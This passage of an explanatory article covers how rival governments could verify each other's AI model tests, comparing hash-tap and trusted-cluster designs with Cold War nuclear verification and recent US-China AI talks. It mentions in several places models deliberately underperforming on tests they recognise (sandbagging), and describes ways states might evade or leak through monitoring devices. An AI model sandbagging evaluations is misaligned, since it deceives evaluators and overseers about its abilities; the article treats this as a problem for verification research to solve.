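Cankaya describes a way to do the last step. The inspectors fill the computer's entire memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it and time the replies. If the computer returns every piece correctly and quickly, it has no room to hide a copy of anything else. Clearing the working memory of a group of computers this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing their disks would take hours. Engineers have only begun to test the method.

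A mutually trusted cluster could also help with sandbagging. The Verifier could train a copy of Heron on a few worked examples, test it again and release only the second score, without the weights leaving the cluster. Ordinary outside evaluators seldom get permission to train the models they test.

A good evaluator often changes the plan after seeing early results, which is difficult if the test may release only one number. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to run the tests. Fixed software leaks the least, but its developers have to anticipate every problem. Human auditors can improvise, but they remember what they see, so the Prover would have to limit their access or even keep them isolated. An AI auditor could improvise inside the cluster, and the Prover could wipe its memory afterwards. But both sides would have to trust the AI auditor, which is a smaller version of the original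 problem.

Another difficulty is that Heron's software may run only on the Prover's type of chip, which the Verifier distrusts. The Verifier can ask the Prover to convert the software for a different chip and compare the results. Imitating the distrusted chip in software would be safer, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it would take around 10,000 times as much computing. They list building trusted clusters among the tasks that remain for researchers and governments.

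### One shared building or three separate judges

Harack and colleagues also want a shared facility, which they call a mutually verified data centre, and would combine it with simple checking devices in each country's own data centres. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

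Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wants something that states could install within weeks or months using existing components. The design assumes that both sides are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world. It works like this:

1. A network tap at the edge of a group of AI machines hashes all the data that passes through. It sends only the hashes out of the building, and both sides store them.
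2. The Prover keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch of it is supposed to contain.
3. Days or years later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover has to supply the matching data, and fails the check if the data is missing or has a different hash.
4. The data goes into three small clusters inside the Prover's own data centre. One uses hardware that the Prover trusts, another uses hardware that the Verifier trusts, and the third belongs to a third party.
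5. Each cluster repeats the computation and decides whether it followed the rules. A verdict leaves the building only if all three agree.

If the Prover's cluster falsely disagreed in order to block a bad verdict, the disagreement itself would trigger an investigation.

The two plans differ most over whether rivals can trust the same chip. A mutually verified data centre requires both sides to inspect its hardware and software until they are satisfied. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on this for complicated processors. A saboteur in the factory can change the chemical make-up of a few transistors without altering the visible layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips. The parts both sides have to trust are simple ones such as a fibre splitter, two strands of glass fused together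 so that each side receives the same light signal, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

They also differ over where confidential data should go. Cankaya wants it to stay in the Prover's building, even when encrypted. A shared data centre, which Harack and colleagues discuss placing in neutral territory, would need some way to receive it. But a single shared site is easier to guard than clusters in every data centre, each containing equipment from a rival power. Cankaya acknowledges this weakness and leaves open which arrangement governments would accept.

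Baker and colleagues' cluster falls between the two. It uses only the Verifier's chips, so the two sides don't have to agree on hardware, but the Prover has to trust the Verifier's computers to identify violations correctly. Cankaya's third cluster would give other countries some evidence about which side was right. That evidence seems worth the extra equipment for a treaty, where an accuser has to convince allies and neutral states.

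A rival's device might leak secrets through the brightness or timing of its light signals, so the Prover would convert each signal to electricity and back to light, then send it on at irregular times. The device might also fail on purpose, because even a missing answer can reveal one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a military model contains a particular kind of data. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before someone investigates.

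Cankaya's system is better at catching routine violations than at finding hidden test runs. If 1% of a data centre's work breaks the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an example. But if Heron's maker ran its 300-question test twenty times while the same machines answered a billion requests, even 10,000 random checks would have only about a 6% chance of including one of those 6,000 questions. To count the runs, the Verifier would need honestly labelled data or a rule that all official tests take place in a monitored cluster.

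The design is a working draft by one person, who lists its open questions and asks readers to find mistakes. No one has built the complete system. One of its hardest problems is telling an attack from an accident, because a hash can also fail to match after a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The checks can't prove a violation if the Prover can blame every mismatch on a fault, and the treaty will collapse if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or more intrusive checks, and using temporary shutdowns and penalties only if the doubts remain.

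### Measuring each other's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure them. The American government favoured a cable buried close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismographs, which work from thousands of kilometres away and reveal less about the bomb.

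The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists took instruments to an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists took theirs to a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The host country also measured each explosion, so both countries had figures for the same test. Each country also gave the other data on five earlier tests to calibrate the seismographs. Two years later they agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

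The experiment let each country learn how the other's instruments behaved before either had to base an accusation on them, though it didn't show whether either had obeyed the limit in the past. Rival AI institutes could learn about each other's tests in the same way, at little risk, by putting the same questions to one open-weight model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and comparing their scores. They would find out how far two honest results can differ, which they need to know before they can recognise a dishonest one.

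Inspecting nuclear warheads is closer to testing a secret model. Radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal its design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which take the measurement inside a closed device and show the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to always show green.

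Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET uses simple hardware that both sides can inspect and software that they write together. It shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyze a simplified radiation measurement. Both are simple because three decades of research, according to Cankaya, have not produced a mutually trusted electronic device more complex than a very basic chip. A machine that runs a large language model is far more complex.

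Rivals can borrow other practices from nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues mention cameras designed to reveal tampering, hosts who accompany inspectors at all times, and inspections during construction to check for hidden rooms. When states use monitoring devices, they can agree on one simple design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. A warhead can be in only one place, but a state can copy a model's weights to a second data centre while inspectors are looking at the first. The weights also change whenever the developer trains the model further, so the inspectors' result may soon describe a model that nobody uses. And a large nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a training run can finish without any sign outsiders would recognise. All these proposals therefore concentrate on chips,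 which are physical objects that inspectors can count and follow from the factory to the scrapyard.

A model can also recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability. In 1988 the inspectors had to worry about the hosts and the instruments, but not about whether observing the explosion would change it.

Software is easier to check than warheads in one way, because inspectors can compare hashes to tell quickly whether two files of weights are identical. Two warheads of the same type are never exactly alike, so an inspector has to decide whether a measurement is close enough to the expected one.

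### What governments do now

Governments already test models together, but mostly with their allies. An international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered safety in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents.

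The institutes concluded from the first exercise that small differences in method, and in how the model had been optimised, could affect the results. CAISI later saw this when a missing prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. If friendly institutes can disagree over a model that anyone can download, rivals would need to agree on a harness and margin of error before a gap between their scores could support an accusation. The exercises also didn't test the hardest problem, protecting a model's weights, because Meta had published Llama's.

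When CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, China had no matching opportunity to examine the American models in the comparison, so the states were not verifying each other's results.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Over the next two days, around the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

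Both governments said the dialogue was meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gives November. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the incident channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to share.

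The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He spoke the week before a planned summit in Shenzhen, and a further summit was expected in Miami in December.

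The agenda, at least as the American side described it, includes evaluation but not verification. Countries that exchange best practices explain how they test their models, but they don't commit to revealing their results, letting each other repeat tests or admitting inspectors. The governments could still use such talks to agree on what a test report should contain, or to arrange a joint test of an open-weight model.

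Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to do little more than let the two governments notify each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that the technical staff for this could work through the existing AI safety institutes. These staff would be well suited to run a joint test later, since they would already know each other.

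Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

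The Joint Verification Experiment also involved rivals, but they had already signed a treaty that set a numerical limit, and both wanted to settle how to measure compliance with it. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI models, so neither yet has to prove a score to the other.
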